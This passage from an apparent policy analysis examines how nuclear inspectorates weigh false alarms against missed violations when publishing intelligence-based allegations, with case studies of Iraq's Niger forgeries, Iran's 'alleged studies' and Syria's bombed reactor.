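The rule also leaves out the harm that publishing a true allegation often does. In the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, for example, publication exposes sources and methods. If D is the harm from publishing a true allegation, the threshold becomes F / (F + M − D). With F and M both at 100 and D at 40, the threshold rises from 50% to about 63%. Once D is as large as M, the agency should never publish, even if it is certain.

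Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, argue that D can become this large because other states react to the news. They model the problem as a game between three states: an enforcer that wants others to obey a rule, a possible violator A, and a bystander B, which stands for the rest of the world. The game goes as follows:

1. Chance decides whether A would gain a lot or a little from breaking the rule.
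2. A breaks the rule or obeys it. The enforcer sees this and B does not.
3. If A has broken the rule, chance decides whether the enforcer can punish it heavily or only lightly.
4. The enforcer publicises the violation or hides it.
5. If the enforcer publicises it, A either gives up its programme and escapes punishment, or carries on and takes the punishment.
6. B decides whether to break the rule too.

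The enforcer gains from each state that complies and pays a small cost for hiding a violation. B also values compliance by others, but it wants weapons of its own if A has them. Suppose each complying state is worth 1 to the enforcer and hiding costs 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the structure of the model and produce its predictions:

| Situation | Enforcer's payoff if it publicises | Enforcer's payoff if it hides |
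|---|---|---|
| A would give up its programme | 2 | 0.9 |
| A would carry on, and B would follow | 0 | 0.9 |
| A would carry on, but B would not follow | 1 | 0.9 |

The enforcer should therefore hide a violation only when it can't reverse A's programme and publicity would lead B to start its own.

This works only if B stays unarmed when it hears nothing. B knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, so it remains somewhat suspicious even then. If B loses 1 by arming against an innocent A and 2 by staying unarmed next to a secretly armed A, it will obey the rule as long as it puts the chance of a hidden programme below one-third. B is also weighing a false alarm against a missed violation, and its threshold has the same form. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A is strongly tempted and an even chance that the enforcer is too weak to stop it. If B hears nothing, it puts the chance of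 a hidden programme at 25% and complies. If the chance of strong temptation is 60%, B's estimate rises to 43% and it arms itself.

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why publicizing one state's violation might lead another state to break the rule. Under the threat mechanism, the second state learns that a neighbour or enemy is building a bomb and wants one for protection. Under the pessimism mechanism, it learns that more states are cheating than it thought and concludes that cheating would do little damage to its reputation. This can happen even if the violator is far away and harmless. The pessimism mechanism comes from sociology and economics, where researchers have found that people obey rules, such as tax laws, partly because they underestimate how often others break them.

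The equations mainly support the threat mechanism. Carnegie and Carson assume that a state's gain from complying doesn't depend on how many others comply, which simplifies the algebra but removes the effect pessimism is supposed to have. In the published model, B reacts to news about A because it wants protection. The evidence for the pessimism mechanism therefore has to come from the historical record.

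Carnegie and Carson looked at 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after 1967, when the norm against new arsenals was taking formal shape. They used declassified American documents to judge whether officials thought each programme was reversible and whether they expected other states to follow. The United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and pre-1990 Iraq, and publicised the other eight programmes. All 13 decisions fit their predictions, although Carnegie and Carson concede that other motives could also explain the silence on Pakistan.

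Israel is the clearest example of concealment. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a weapon and that no American pressure would make it give the weapon up. Officials feared that Arab states would seek a bomb or Soviet nuclear protection. In one paper, the State Department also warned that other capable countries would be less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is almost an explicit statement of the pessimism mechanism. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." After Prime Minister Golda Meir visited Washington that September, the two governments kept the arsenal secret on the understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon.

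South Korea began a weapons programme in the mid-1970s, and American officials again feared a reaction in the region. This time they had a lot of leverage, including military aid, loans and the security guarantee. They consulted possible nuclear suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut support. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

Brazil would not bend to pressure either, but Argentina was the only neighbour likely to respond, and the two countries were already talking. The United States publicised Brazil's programme, and the pressure annoyed both governments so much that they began to cooperate.

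These cases are persuasive evidence of how American officials reasoned, since the documents were secret and the people writing the memos had no audience to impress. They are a weaker test of the whole theory. Only Brazil and Argentina contradict a simpler theory, that the United States hides whatever it can't reverse, and Carnegie and Carson themselves describe those two cases as closely linked. They also count private briefings to other governments as publicity, so "publicise" in their results can mean something much quieter than a press conference.

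The cases count fairly strongly against several other explanations. The United States concealed intelligence about the Iraqi and Indian programmes although neither country was an ally, so it wasn't simply protecting its friends. It publicised programmes in Brazil and Argentina that it expected to continue, so fear of looking powerless doesn't explain the pattern. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain it either, since the United States hid the programme of Iraq, which was a member, and exposed that of Algeria, which was not.

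It is harder to say whether concealment worked. In an early slide presentation, also titled *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2014) called the Israeli case a success, with no major leaks until the 1980s. In their later article, they acknowledge that the New York Times reported the arsenal in 1970. Officials had expected some leaks and hoped doubt would be enough to hold other states back for five or ten years. The Iraqi case turned out worse, as the world learned of the programme after the 1991 war. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that the IAEA gained stronger powers partly because of fears that American concealment of several violations was eroding the non-proliferation regime.

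### Does this apply to an inspectorate?

The enforcer in Carnegie and Carson's model is a powerful state, in practice the United States. It knows whether A has broken the rule, and it can't publicise a violation that never happened. Carnegie and Carson say that relaxing this assumption would not change their basic results. An oversight body with a tip that has a 34% chance of being true is in a different position, because its main worry is a false alarm.

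The mechanisms still matter to such a body. If B arms itself in response to a false allegation, the alarm has caused real proliferation. Publicity also works best in the model when A reassures B by giving up its programme. An innocent A has no programme to give up, so it can only deny the charge, as a guilty state would, and B may take the denial for defiance. The risk of reactive violations therefore increases both D, the harm from publishing a true allegation, and F, the harm from publishing a false one. It is a good reason to want more evidence before publishing a claim about a country with nervous neighbours.

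An inspectorate would be unwise to copy the enforcer's willingness to hide confirmed violations. The United States could conceal one programme and still influence B through its armies, aid and alliances, but an inspectorate relies mostly on its reports. If B believes that the inspectorate publishes every violation it confirms, B can take silence to mean that it has confirmed none. Once B learns that the inspectorate sometimes hides violations for the good of the regime, B has much less reason to trust a clean report.

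Carnegie and Carson recognise this cost. An enforcer would often benefit if other states trusted it to report everything, but it can't credibly promise that, because it will prefer to hide violations it can't reverse. They suggest that an international organisation may partly solve the problem, since many states take part in its work and its conclusions are usually more open. On their theory, an inspectorate therefore has a reason to keep less discretion than a government has.

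### Duty, fairness and who pays

The IAEA's legal duties also limit how far it can weigh the harms of disclosure. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that this wording is mandatory. Once the Board has found non-compliance, it cannot legally withhold the finding from the Security Council on the grounds that publicity would upset neighbouring states.

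The duty to report non-compliance is looser in practice. Findlay calls automatic reporting unworkable because inspectors find many small errors that they can settle with the state. Member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and since 2003 the agency's staff have not considered themselves bound to use the term. Findlay approves because he thinks the Board should take responsibility for judging non-compliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* is more critical and points out that Iran has tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the agency reported different countries' violations.

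An unverified tip doesn't trigger the duty, so the agency still has to weigh a false alarm against a missed violation. But an official who fears the consequences of a finding has an incentive to avoid making one by leaving the matter under investigation, and nobody can identify the day the duty began.

Fairness to the accused doesn't fit easily into the formula either. If the allegation has an 84% chance of being true, the agency may decide that publication is worthwhile on average, but an innocent state may still face sanctions, or even an attack, over a plant it never built. Findlay thinks an accused state is right to want to see as much of the case against it as possible. The agency's estimate is also less reliable until the state has answered.

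A state with a history of cheating has a higher prior probability of violation, so the agency needs less new evidence to publish an allegation against it. That seems reasonable, but analysts may also raise the prior because a state has dangerous neighbours, a hostile government or a large nuclear industry, none of which is an offence. The agency could then have the same evidence against two states and publicly accuse only one. It could require a minimum amount of evidence specific to the allegation, whatever the prior, though it would then sometimes wait too long to publish.

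The people who decide also bear only a small part of the harm. Sanctions or bombing would hurt the accused country's population, and a missed violation would mainly hurt its neighbours. Agency officials mostly risk their reputations, and they risk more from a false alarm, which can be traced to a particular decision, than from a missed violation, which may stay hidden until the responsible official has retired. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad for the world, so that the threshold should be 50%, but officials expect to be blamed for every false alarm and only one missed violation in five. Their personal threshold would then be 83%. After a scandal over a missed warning, it might fall well below 50%.

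The 35 governments on the Board have their own thresholds. A country within missile range of the warehouse will probably want to hear about a 34% chance, and Carnegie and Carson note that states most concerned with defending themselves may want as much information about violations as possible. The accused state's allies will demand something close to proof. The supplier may gain from the accusation and lose very little if it is false, because the agency's name is on the report.

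## Publishing or rejecting contested intelligence: Iraq in 2003 and Iran from 2008 to 2015

Twice in nine years, the IAEA had to judge intelligence that powerful governments wanted it to accept. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase were fake. In November 2011 it told its Board that a large collection of documents about Iranian weapons research was credible overall. Its inspectors could check most of the claims about Iraq themselves, but they never had that kind of access in Iran. Some of the sharpest criticism of the agency's report on Iran came from former IAEA staff.

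### The Niger documents

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. By then the American and British governments were claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and had sought uranium in Africa. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* traces the uranium claim to October 2001, when a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, told the CIA that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report from the same service included what it called the verbatim text of the agreement. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of papers about the alleged deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau circulated them to other agencies with a warning that it seriously doubted their authenticity.

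On 19 December the State Department publicly accused Iraq of omitting the Niger deal from its weapons declaration. The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence, but American officials did not hand over the papers until 4 February 2003, when they told the agency that they could not confirm the reports.

Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, was travelling constantly with ElBaradei at the time. He recalled in the PNNL conversations that when he finally had a couple of hours to read the dozen or so pages, something was obviously wrong. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* describes problems with two letters. One, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The other, supposedly from Niger's president, had a fake signature and errors that a senior agency official thought anyone could have found with Google.

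According to ElBaradei's statement to the Security Council, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA then sought to confirm that the papers were forged by questioning the governments of Iraq and Niger, which denied the sale. Iraq suggested that an official's tour of several African countries in February 1999 might have started the story. The agency also obtained real correspondence from Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed that the papers were forged. The agency told the American mission in Vienna on 3 March, and ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March.

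Delay and translation partly explain how the papers got as far as Baute. According to a government summary posted by the US Department of Justice, the CIA received translations from the State Department only on 7 February, three days after the IAEA had received the documents. Errors of format and grammar that were important clues in the originals had been lost in translation.

The claim also seemed to have corroboration. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. On 4 March 2003 the United States learned that the French had relied on the same forgeries. The CIA concluded that month that the original foreign reports were also based on forged documents. The reports from two foreign governments and the journalist's papers therefore amounted to a single piece of forged evidence. British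 officials maintained that they had separate, reliable intelligence but did not disclose it.

A claim may be true even if a document supporting it is forged. The IAEA made this point explicitly in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), which went to the Council that April. The agency had found the specific allegations unfounded, but it couldn't conclude from this that Iraq had never sought uranium, and it intended to keep looking. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of any such attempt.

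### The aluminium tubes

The aluminium tubes were a harder problem because Iraq really had tried to buy them, in large quantities. They were high-strength and 81 millimetres across, and the dispute was about their purpose. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. American officials suspected they were for centrifuges, partly because Iraq had specified the dimensions more precisely than a simple rocket seemed to require.

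The agency brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture and investigated the rocket explanation in detail. Iraq supplied design documents, purchase records, samples and the minutes of committee meetings. Inspectors used these and interviews to reconstruct a fairly ordinary engineering failure. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had measured a small number of imported rockets and copied the dimensions, but the copies worked badly. The project stalled for long periods, and several committees reviewed it, each changing the specifications again. This history explained why Iraq had demanded such precision, without assuming that it was building centrifuges.

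ElBaradei's team also asked whether Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges, and thought it highly unlikely that the country could manage the necessary redesign. This made the conclusion less dependent on Iraqi honesty, since forged committee minutes wouldn't change whether the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. The agency still told the Council only that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges, and that it would continue investigating.

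The agency was more cautious about magnets, which centrifuges also need. None of the magnets Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing, but the agency thought Iraqi engineers probably knew how to make suitable ones, and ElBaradei said the review was unfinished. The US Senate Intelligence Committee later agreed with the agency about the tubes. According to a summary by OnTheIssues (2004), the committee's 2004 report concluded that the available intelligence pointed to a conventional rocket programme.

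### What inspectors found at the named sites

National agencies also gave inspectors a list of places to visit. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February. Around a dozen countries had provided potentially relevant information, and the inspectors had acted on much of it.

Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* reported in January that inspectors had visited 13 major sites named by American and British intelligence and found no sign of renewed weapons work. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*, Blix later put the number of sites where the two countries' agencies had said there were banned weapons at about three dozen. Inspectors found no evidence of the weapons.

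In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix said that intelligence from all countries had led to finds in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. An account published by the IAEA lists the finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. The documents fitted earlier reports that Iraq was hiding its archives in private houses, but they might also have belonged to a scientist who took his work home. Blix publicly asked whether the warheads were the tip of an iceberg or fragments of one that had broken up long ago, and by June 2003 he leaned towards the second explanation.

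A long run of empty sites should reduce inspectors' confidence in whoever chose them, even though a single empty site reveals little about the rest of the country. If each of 36 tips had independently had even a 10% chance of leading to banned weapons, the chance of finding none would have been about 2%. The tips probably weren't independent, because many came from defectors and one bad source could account for several failures. In that case, inspectors would also have reason to distrust the remaining tips from that source.

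Blix suspected that Iraq still had anthrax, and Iraq had failed to account for large quantities of other material. But he repeatedly warned the Council not to treat "not accounted for" as meaning "existing". ElBaradei could be more definite about nuclear weapons. His agency had the known Iraqi uranium under seal, found no discrepancies when it checked the stock again, and saw no sign that anyone had rebuilt the old uranium-processing plants.

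### Why the rejection didn't prevent the war

ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Two days later Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the IAEA had missed the Iraqi programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Blix, who had run the agency until 1997, accepted part of the charge about 1991 and pointed out that the CIA had missed the undeclared plants too. The papers that surfaced in 1995 described a crash programme from 1990 and 1991 that had already failed, and Blix did not know which 1998 failure Rice meant.

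On 11 March, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) stated that the agency's analysts did not dispute the finding on the documents. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney nevertheless said the IAEA was wrong that Iraq had no active programme. Late that night, according to an IAEA press release, the US government advised ElBaradei to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad. The invasion began on 19 March.

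The United States' delay in handing over the documents was part of the problem. The agency took 27 days to reach a verdict on them. If it had received them when it asked, it could have reached that verdict by mid-January, before President Bush repeated the African uranium claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January. Instead, the Council heard about the forgeries 12 days before the war.

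An earlier verdict might not have been enough either. Congress had authorised force in October, and the case for war included chemical and biological weapons, which were outside the IAEA's mandate. In the meeting record published by the United Nations (2003), Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, attributed Iraq's limited progress to the army on its border, while Jack Straw, his British counterpart, argued that open-ended inspections could not disarm Iraq without its full cooperation. France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue. ElBaradei's findings supported their position but did not refute Powell's or Straw's arguments.

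Some leaders also had a very low threshold for action. Tony Blair told a British inquiry in 2010 that the invasion was right even if there was only a possibility that Iraq could develop weapons of mass destruction. A government that considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a false alarm will act on a 1% chance of a violation, and no inspectorate can guarantee that it will get the chance below that in a country the size of Iraq.

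The agency's reputation recovered after the war. Rice acknowledged in June 2003 that the intelligence behind the Niger claim was mistaken. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) attributes ElBaradei and the agency's 2005 Nobel Peace Prize partly to their rejection of the intelligence on Iraq. Laura Rockwood, the former agency lawyer, thinks the affair proved that the agency could evaluate the intelligence it received and wouldn't take it at face value. Many member states concluded instead that intelligence from governments was dangerous. Iran gained a precedent too, and began to ask why the agency wasn't treating the documents about Iran the same way.

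### The "alleged studies"

In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA material about secret Iranian research, reportedly from a laptop. The material described three projects, which the agency called the "alleged studies": a process to make uranium tetrafluoride, or "green salt", an intermediate step towards enrichment; tests of high explosives; and the redesign of a missile's nose cone to hold what looked like a nuclear warhead.

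The origin of this material is disputed. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, relays one version from the journalist Gareth Porter. Citing a former German official, Porter wrote that German intelligence had obtained the documents in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. The group's political wing is the National Council of Resistance of Iran. A member of the group might well have had access to genuine secrets, but would also have had a motive to invent them.

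In August 2007 ElBaradei and Iran agreed on a plan to settle the agency's remaining questions one by one. By early 2008 the alleged studies were the main issue left. In February Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, showed member states a selection of the documents and some film. In May the agency listed the main documents in a report to the Board and explained that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and didn't have permission to give Iran copies.

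Iran called the documents forgeries but accepted that some of the names, places and activities in them were real. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), an article very hostile to the agency, Iran objected that the papers had none of the security markings and seals expected on secret documents. It also disputed handwritten notes on a May 2003 letter that supposedly tied a private contractor to the studies. The article contrasts the agency's apparent lack of concern about these objections with its careful examination of the Niger papers.

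The comparison is partly fair, because a missing seal is the kind of clue that Baute's team would have pursued. But the Niger test worked because the agency could compare the suspect letters with real ones from the same ministries. It had no similar collection of secret Iranian military correspondence, and Iran was unlikely to provide one. Electronic copies also lack the paper, ink and stamps a forensic examiner would want to see. The agency was therefore less able to detect a forgery in the Iranian case, so its failure to find one was weaker evidence that the documents were real.

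By 2009, safeguards department staff had written a long internal assessment of the evidence. According to excerpts that the Institute for Science and International Security published that October, they thought Iran had enough information to design and build a workable bomb. ElBaradei left the assessment out of his reports to the Board, and French and Israeli officials complained that he was withholding evidence. He told the Board in September that the accusations were politically motivated and baseless. After the Associated Press described the draft assessment, the agency announced that it had "no concrete proof" of an Iranian weapons programme.

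ElBaradei had reasonable grounds for withholding the material. It was largely unverified, Iran hadn't seen most of it, and the press might easily have reported an estimate of what Iran could build as a finding about what it was building. But member states now knew that some of his own experts held a stronger view than the one in his reports. Some governments saw him as protecting Iran because he didn't publish, though others would have seen him as serving the United States if he had.

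### The November 2011 annex

Amano replaced ElBaradei in December 2009. He published much of the evidence in his report of 8 November 2011 (GOV/2011/65), in a long annex on possible military aspects of Iran's programme. The agency stated that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear bomb under a structured programme until the end of 2003, that some of this work had continued afterwards, and that some might still be going on.

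The annex contained an unusually full account of the evidence:

- The alleged studies documents ran to more than a thousand pages. They included correspondence, reports, presentations, videos and engineering drawings. Agency staff had met the governments that supplied them, asked about their forensic tests and tried to learn more about the underlying sources.
- More than ten member states had supplied other material, such as purchase records, financial records and details of foreign travel. In the agency's view this tended to corroborate the documents and went beyond them.
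- The agency had done its own research with satellite images and published papers. Its staff had also interviewed people involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology.
- Iran had confirmed some facts, but many of its answers were late, vague or contradictory.

The agency concluded that the information was "overall, credible", mainly because it came from many independent sources and was consistent about people, dates and technical content.

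This verdict covered the whole collection, so readers had to judge the evidence for each claim separately. The account of the programme before 2004 drew on several kinds of source. The evidence for later work was thinner, and the claim that Iran had modelled nuclear explosions on computers in 2008 and 2009, for example, came from two member states. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the information from ten governments had ten separate origins. The agency had questioned the suppliers of the information about this, which is better than just counting governments, but the French "confirmation" of the Niger deal had also looked independent until somebody compared the documents.

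Ten days after the report, the Board expressed deep and increasing concern. Jenkins believes that the annex persuaded European governments to adopt harsh economic sanctions and helped align Asian governments with the United States. Hibbs calls publication a calculated risk.

The agency risked being wrong, being right but unable to show the evidence, and looking partisan however good its evidence was. More accurate analysis would protect it from the first risk but do little about the other two.

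### The charge of partisanship and the leaked graph

Russia objected immediately. Its diplomats already called the agency's approach "intelligence-driven", a play on the agency's own phrase, "information-driven safeguards". Hibbs describes their worry as partly strategic, because if the agency accepted bad information, it might give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had friends and interests. Russia also disliked how the agency had handled information that a former Soviet weapons scientist had worked in Iran, and had been surprised in 2009 by American intelligence about the secret enrichment plant at Fordow.

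Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, expanded on the charge in the Board, claiming to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries. He argued that Western states were using the allegations to turn inspections into unrestricted access to developing countries' national security matters. The revelations about American spying through UNSCOM had made this fear more credible.

In late November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, with writing in Persian, that apparently showed calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. The agency claimed in its headline that the graph suggested Iran was working on a bomb. It acknowledged that the graph came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme, who wanted to strengthen the argument for stopping it. Diplomats in Vienna speculated that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials hoped to spoil negotiations with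 Iran.

The graph was poor evidence. Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, soon pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its energy and power curves disagreed by a factor of about a million. The error might have come from a careless forger or a careless Iranian researcher. Hibbs made the more basic criticism that outsiders knew too little about the document to draw any conclusion about Iran from it, and that there was already plenty of other evidence of past weapons-related work.

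Hibbs was more worried about the agency. From conversations in Vienna, he believed that it had probably seen the graph before the leak and that its staff had argued about whether the graph was genuine. Amano refused to confirm or deny this, and Hibbs thought Amano was right. Confirming it would have revealed a supplier's secret and tied the annex to a document with an obvious mistake. If Amano had denied it, reporters would have asked about the next leaked document, and a refusal to answer would then have looked like confirmation. His silence also meant that he couldn't explain what weight, if any, the agency had given the graph.

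Hibbs concluded that governments would cooperate with the new approach to safeguards only if they trusted the agency with information of this kind, and that otherwise a coalition of unwilling members could obstruct the approach. He partly blamed the agency, whose specialists had spent years redesigning safeguards under a series of obscure labels without explaining the changes to member states. In a talk in Washington that December, Amano answered that the changes had basic support, that the disagreement was over how far they should go, and that he was willing to take members' questions.

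The agency also tried to prevent further leaks. Ramsey, in *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility*, cites a Guardian report that it had reduced the number of staff who handled the most sensitive material. The measures apparently included keeping Persian speakers out of the safeguards department's work on Iranian documents. If so, the agency was making the same mistake as the CIA, which had lost its best clues to the Niger forgery when the documents were translated.

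### Evidence that the accused cannot see

In October 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, made a more precise objection at an agency symposium. He accepted that the agency may use all relevant information, including material from governments, organisations and private individuals, but complained that nothing guaranteed the information was accurate and authentic. He said the agency's staff decided by themselves what to use, and member states had to trust them. He added that interested parties still made false allegations to pressure a state, and that war or peace sometimes depended on the result.

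His remedy, as Jenkins quotes it, is that whenever the agency uses information its own inspectors didn't collect, it should disclose the origin and defend the information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He would also give every state the right to defend itself publicly against false accusations.

Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who had both worked at the agency during the Iranian investigation, made a similar criticism in an assessment that Jenkins discusses. They said the agency had no established process for sharing intelligence with the accused state or the Board, and warned that it must not become a service that tells intelligence agencies which of their claims are true. They preferred the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where a government that suspects another presents its case and evidence to the executive council and the accused government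 answers. The council can then stop the proposed inspection. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the equivalent council would have to approve an inspection.

These procedures make the accusing government responsible for its claim, so a false claim damages that government much more than the inspectorate. But the government also has to expose its evidence, and perhaps its source, to the state it is accusing. Carnegie and Carson's theory suggests that this risk helps explain why no government asked for such an inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, although governments also had diplomatic reasons for restraint.

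Berdennikov's rule would probably have a similar effect at the IAEA. A supplier that expected the agency to name it and discuss its source before 35 governments would often withhold the information. The agency's main reply to its critics has been that it corroborates outside information and relies mostly on what inspected states provide. This is a reasonable description of good practice, but critics who doubt the agency's judgement would have to rely on that judgement to accept the reply.

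The agency could meet part of the Russian demand without naming anyone. It could tell the Board how many independent sources support each claim, whether it has seen originals or copies, and what the accused state has been allowed to examine. The governments that supply intelligence sometimes make even this difficult. Hibbs notes that they degrade photographs before handing them over, to hide what their cameras can do, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate.

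### How much of the annex held up

Jenkins thought it reasonable to doubt the documents, though he acknowledged there was no proof that they were forged. He pointed to unexplained errors and anomalies in the alleged studies, and to a motive for forgery. In autumn 2007 the United States, Britain, France and Israel were furious that ElBaradei was close to settling his last questions about Iran, because they would then lose a way to put pressure on Tehran. New information that seemed to support the alleged studies arrived soon afterwards. Jenkins wondered whether states willing to sabotage Iranian centrifuges would have hesitated to forge a few documents.

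Motive and timing justify a closer look, but they can't show that a particular document is false. A government that feared the investigation was about to close would also have had reason to hand over genuine intelligence it had been withholding. Later evidence makes wholesale forgery look unlikely, especially the archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018, before the Turquzabad inspections, though that archive too came from one of Iran's main accusers.

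The agency gave its own final answer on 2 December 2015, in GOV/2015/68. Iran had agreed to a timetable for settling the questions alongside that July's nuclear deal with six world powers. It provided written explanations, and agency staff held technical meetings and visited some sites. The main results were:

| Subject | Annex of 2011 | Assessment of 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before 2004 | A structured programme | A coordinated effort, which did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and some technical skills | Upheld, but narrowed |
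| Later work | Some continued, and some might be ongoing | Some activities after 2003, but no credible indications after 2009 | Narrowed |
| Green salt | A possible secret source of uranium for enrichment | A flawed, low-quality design, and no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since admitted | Narrowed |
| Fast detonators | Relevant to a bomb, with few other uses | Relevant to a bomb, with growing civilian and conventional military use | Upheld, with a caveat |
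| Computer models of a nuclear explosion | Work in 2008 and 2009 of particular concern | Work before 2004 and from 2005 to 2009, but incomplete and fragmented | Upheld, but narrowed |
| Explosives chamber at the Parchin military site | A large vessel suitable for bomb-related tests | No chamber found, and Iran's account of the building not supported by the evidence | Left open |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | Some indications | No new information | Left open |

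The 2015 assessment contradicts Iran's claim that it had never worked on a bomb. It also makes the 2011 report look somewhat too alarming about Iran's activities at the time. The agency had written only that some work might be continuing, so its statement wasn't strictly false. But governments deciding on sanctions or an attack cared much more about current work than about what Iranian scientists had done ten years earlier, and the evidence for current work was the weakest part of the annex.

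The delay made verification harder at Parchin. The agency asked to visit a building there in early 2012. Satellite images then showed extensive demolition, earth-moving and construction, and the building was empty when inspectors got in in September 2015. Iranian technicians took samples under agency surveillance, and the laboratories found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency reported that Iran's alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

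On 15 December 2015 the Board closed its consideration of the matter, although the purpose of the building at Parchin was still unresolved. The agency had not withdrawn its finding of past weapons work or published the documents behind it, and Iran continued to deny having done the work.

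## Silence and delay: Syria, Fordow and Turquzabad

Russia and Iran criticized the IAEA for disclosing too much in its 2011 report on Iran. In other cases, somebody knew about a hidden nuclear site and the warning came late. Governments withheld intelligence from the agency about a site in Syria and the Fordow enrichment plant in Iran. Israel accused the agency of doing nothing with intelligence it already had about Turquzabad, a district of Tehran.

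### Why the agency learned of Dair Alzour so late

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and others call al-Kibar. No member state told the agency about the building until 24 April 2008, when the United States said it had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet operating and had no fuel in it. American officials briefed Congress and the press the same day. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) accused Syria of building the reactor with North Korean help.

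American intelligence agencies had collected information on nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea since 2001, but officials said they could not conclude the building was a reactor until spring 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. One of them, quoted by Mother Jones, said new information had then made the evidence conclusive and the government began to discuss what to do. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President George W. Bush recalls that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the building. Bush preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force, and Israel carried out the attack itself. Telling the IAEA that summer would have warned Syria and made a surprise attack much harder.

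After the attack, American officials had a different reason to stay silent. They told The Washington Times (2008) that they had not wanted to goad Syria into retaliating against Israel. Another article in the newspaper, *Nuclear disclosure* (2008), attributes the eventual announcement to pressure from Congress and rising tension in the Middle East. Congressional aides suspected that the administration was trying to protect its nuclear talks with North Korea from critics.

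Fear of a war is a good reason not to hold a press conference, but a weaker reason not to brief a few IAEA officials in private. A private briefing still carried a real risk, because the agency would eventually have had to question Syria and the story might have leaked. But by withholding the information, the United States was also deciding for the agency that it could do nothing useful with it.

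In *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, ElBaradei (2008) deplored the delay, which had prevented his staff from checking the claim. He also criticised Israel for using force before anyone had tried to verify it. According to Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*, John Rood, an American official, had told him about the evidence by telephone.

The agency wrote to Syria on 2 May 2008, and its inspectors reached the site on 23 June, 291 days after the bombing. For 231 of those days the agency had no information from any government.

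By then the Syrians had removed much of the evidence. The first commercial satellite image the agency could obtain, from 24 October 2007, already showed large-scale clearing and levelling. Images from a member state later showed that, over seven weeks, workers had recovered equipment from the ruins, covering parts of the building as they went, then demolished and buried the rest.

An American tip on the day of the bombing would probably have come too late as well. The agency's inspectors reached the site 60 days after the actual tip, so at the same pace they would have arrived in early November, after Syria had cleared the site. They could have seen the building standing only if the tip had come before the bombing. Syria might have refused to let them in, but it could not have moved a half-built reactor, and the Board could have compared Syria's explanations with photographs.

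The argument for bombing first was that the reactor was close to operation. An attack on a working reactor could spread radioactive material, so a government that expected inspections to fail had reason to act before Syria loaded the fuel. This explains Israel's hurry, but evidence was still lost, and for the next 18 years much of the dispute about Syria was about what the building had been.

### How the agency reached "very likely"

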